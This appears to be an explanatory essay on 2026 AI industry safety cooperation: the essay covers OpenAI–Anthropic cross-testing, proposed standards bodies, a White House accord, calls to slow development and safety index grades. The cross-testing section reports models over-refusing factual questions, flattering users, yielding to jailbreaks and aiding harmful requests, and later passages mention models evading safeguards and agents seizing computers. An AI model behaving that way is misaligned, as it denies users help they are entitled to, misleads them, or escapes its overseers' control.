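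Governments now want these reports too. In October a White House task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The United States has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the tests would measure how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results that August.

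| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, without looking anything up | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but gave more false answers |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models resisted them less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Conflicting instructions from developer and user | OpenAI | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
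| Requests for help with harmful acts | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than the Claude models |
| Excessive agreement with the user | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had this problem to some degree |

The first result shows why a single safety score can mislead. A model that declines 70 of 100 questions can give at most 30 false answers, but it doesn't help someone who needs answers to the 70 it declined.

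Anthropic reported that, in most of its tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this result if it had wanted only good publicity.

The exercise could not prevent a dangerous release, because customers were already using all six models. Each company also chose tests it had designed with its own models in mind, so the results don't rank the two companies fairly. The companies called the exercise a pilot and did not commit to a schedule for repeating it. A single round can't show whether either company's models became safer.

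Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it could reveal a company's plans to its competitor. An outside evaluator avoids much of this problem, as the neutral hosts did for drug companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR continuous access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

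*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic gave the evaluators access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

### From a public watchdog to a private one

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body on 14 July 2026, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out how the body would work:

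1. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier", and update them as AI improves.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would work with federal agencies to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

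Developers would help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer.

The White House drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft lacked support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. White House officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

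On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were setting up a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The plan differs from Hassabis's proposal in several ways.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority, as planned in September |
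|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes | No |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies | Support for outside testers; the planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself |
| Other duties | Promote good practice and outside auditing | Set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises |
| Developers covered | Any whose model passes the benchmarks | The same in principle, but probably not Meta or most open-source developers at first |
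| Penalty for failing | Eventually, no release in the United States | Undecided |
| Slowing development | The body could coordinate it | Not among the reported duties |

The Standards Authority's lack of a penalty matters most. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion can end the firm's business because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. An AI developer that left the Standards Authority could release its next model the following day. In the earlier testing example, where the winner earned 100, a penalty below 16.5 was too small to make a firm test. A regulator and an insurer back the nuclear industry's peer review, but the self-driving consortium AVSC has neither.

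Certification could partly replace a legal penalty if customers required it. If governments, banks and insurers bought only from certified developers, for example, a developer that left would lose those sales. The three companies would still have to agree to a standard that they might sometimes fail.

### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, objects to large developers writing the rules for everyone else. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Gomez called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". Gomez accepts that AI needs safeguards, but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect.

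Small companies have reason to worry, because testing costs take a larger share of their revenue. If an approval cost $20 million, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion would spend 0.03% of it, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. The companies in charge might also prefer to keep competitors out, as in Yi's model of joint ventures whose members control admission.

Hassabis's proposal would answer some of this criticism, since it exempts models below the frontier and gives open-source developers seats on the board. The later plan is less reassuring. Meta and many open-source developers would probably avoid the first assessments, but once their models became capable enough, they could be subject to standards that three competitors had already written without them.

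Independent experts may also be hard to find. 李 reports that the planners considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, although they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano advises the US government's AI testing centre but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A common remedy would be for members with ties to a developer to step aside when the body judges that developer's models.

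One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create institutions in response to public worry. The forum and the Standards Authority would both work on safety standards, so the Authority needs to do something the forum can't, such as certifying auditors or judging whether developers keep their promises.

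### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the chief executives of two of them had opposed the earlier plan.

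Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). He knows the FINRA model of self-regulation well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

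The Standards Authority could therefore still get federal backing, or the task force could take over its work. By early December the three companies had not announced the Authority's launch.

On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

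These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, which few earlier pledges did. But the quality of an audit is harder to verify than whether a company hired an auditor. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor, much as Cruise and GM chose the law firm that investigated them, can pick a lenient one or limit what it examines. Having an independent body certify auditors would help, as would requiring auditors to publish their main findings.

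The accord is not binding, although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it does, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure but faces no fixed penalty.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone, a problem the two firms in the testing example also had.

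The petition had management's support, at least at OpenAI. Sam Altman said the company had helped to shape the wording, and told reporters that slowing down as models become more powerful was "in everyone's interest".

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It proposes three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Developers give outside evaluators continuous access, as Anthropic has begun to do.
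- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI can advance without checks, with government help where competition law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei wants to give developers enough time to make each model safe and let evaluators confirm it, without stopping training altogether. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

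Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Huang called the warnings "irresponsible" and said that predictions of human extinction had no scientific basis.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. One benefit Amodei lists is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

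That is a reason to have someone other than the leader set the limits, and to check whether Anthropic supports rules that could make it lose its lead. The proposal could still be right, because the leading company's restraint matters most to safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much government involvement they need to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that companies could do so without an antitrust exemption, as airlines do, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to mediate or at least permit cooperation. They may both be right, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general, while limits on the pace of development carry much more legal risk. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies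 that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also signed a British-backed set of ten principles for "human-centred" AI by early December. A company can sign several overlapping pledges without changing anything it does. Pledges with a date or an outside check are more useful.

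Congress may offer a stronger alternative to a voluntary pledge. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve, and would put government evaluators inside companies. A legal limit would bind companies that refused to sign a pledge, and the others would not need to make an agreement that could violate antitrust law. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

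There is some evidence of restraint. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause was costly and followed a specific safety failure, so it is better evidence of commitment than a signature. However, OpenAI paused after an accident, whereas Amodei's plan would require companies to slow down before one.

### Why the companies are cooperating

The order of events in 2026 helps to separate the possible motives.

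| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that an unreleased model can find and exploit serious software flaws |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a standards body |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay on slowing down |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it has been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks |
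| 24 September | News of the Standards Authority appears |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

Anthropic's call for a pause and Hassabis's proposal both came before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in did not start the push for cooperation, though it probably sped it up. The three companies seem to have begun their joint work in the weeks after the disclosure, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* confirms that they were talking before Amodei's essay appeared.

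Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in, and the fact that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight, but planned a private one when the executive order stalled. The stalled order explains why the body was private better than it explains why the companies cooperated. Their preference for federal oversight weakens the charge that they created the Standards Authority to avoid regulation, though it doesn't rule out that they wanted regulation they could influence.

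Cost seems to have played a small part. Neither of Amodei's reasons for slowing down concerns money, and Hassabis expects the standards body to need substantial funding from the industry. Axios treats the expense of AI as an obstacle to slowing down, since about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. A company that has promised investors rapid growth can't easily tell them it plans to slow down.

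A joint slowdown could save AI developers money. They drive up their own costs by trying to outdo one another, so an agreement that limited all of them would let each spend less without falling behind. A company that wanted these savings would have good reason to present the agreement as a safety measure.

Anthropic has pushed harder for limits than OpenAI, even though OpenAI is losing far more money. This suggests that saving money is not the main motive. Anthropic's computing commitments are also mostly fixed, so limits would save it little in the near future.

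AI developers cooperate on safety mainly because they fear what their products might do, and a company that took precautions alone could fall behind its rivals. Their costs matter indirectly, by making each company more reluctant to take that risk. In car and chip making, by contrast, companies form joint ventures to share costs.

### Have members' own practices improved?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. The December 2024 and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index* give a rough comparison of companies before and after the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025.

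| Company | Forum member | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | D+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | F | D |
| xAI | No | D− | D |
| Zhipu AI | No | D | D |

All four members improved, but so did xAI, a non-member. Meta had been a member for more than a year and still got the same grade as the two non-members. The institute also changed some of its criteria between the two editions, and six companies are too few to separate the effect of membership from other changes that year. The grades show modest progress but provide little evidence that the forum caused it.

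The index measures what companies publish and promise more easily than what they do. A company can raise its grade by releasing a safety plan, even if the plan never delays a product. In December 2025, no company scored above a D for its preparations to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Losing control of such AI is the danger that most worries Amodei and the petitioners.

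Competition for staff may have improved safety practices more than formal cooperation has. Amodei says that when a safety practice persuades new employees to choose Anthropic, the company asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. The claim makes Anthropic look good and is hard to check. If it is true, a merger between leading developers would weaken this pressure, because researchers looking for a more careful employer would have fewer options.
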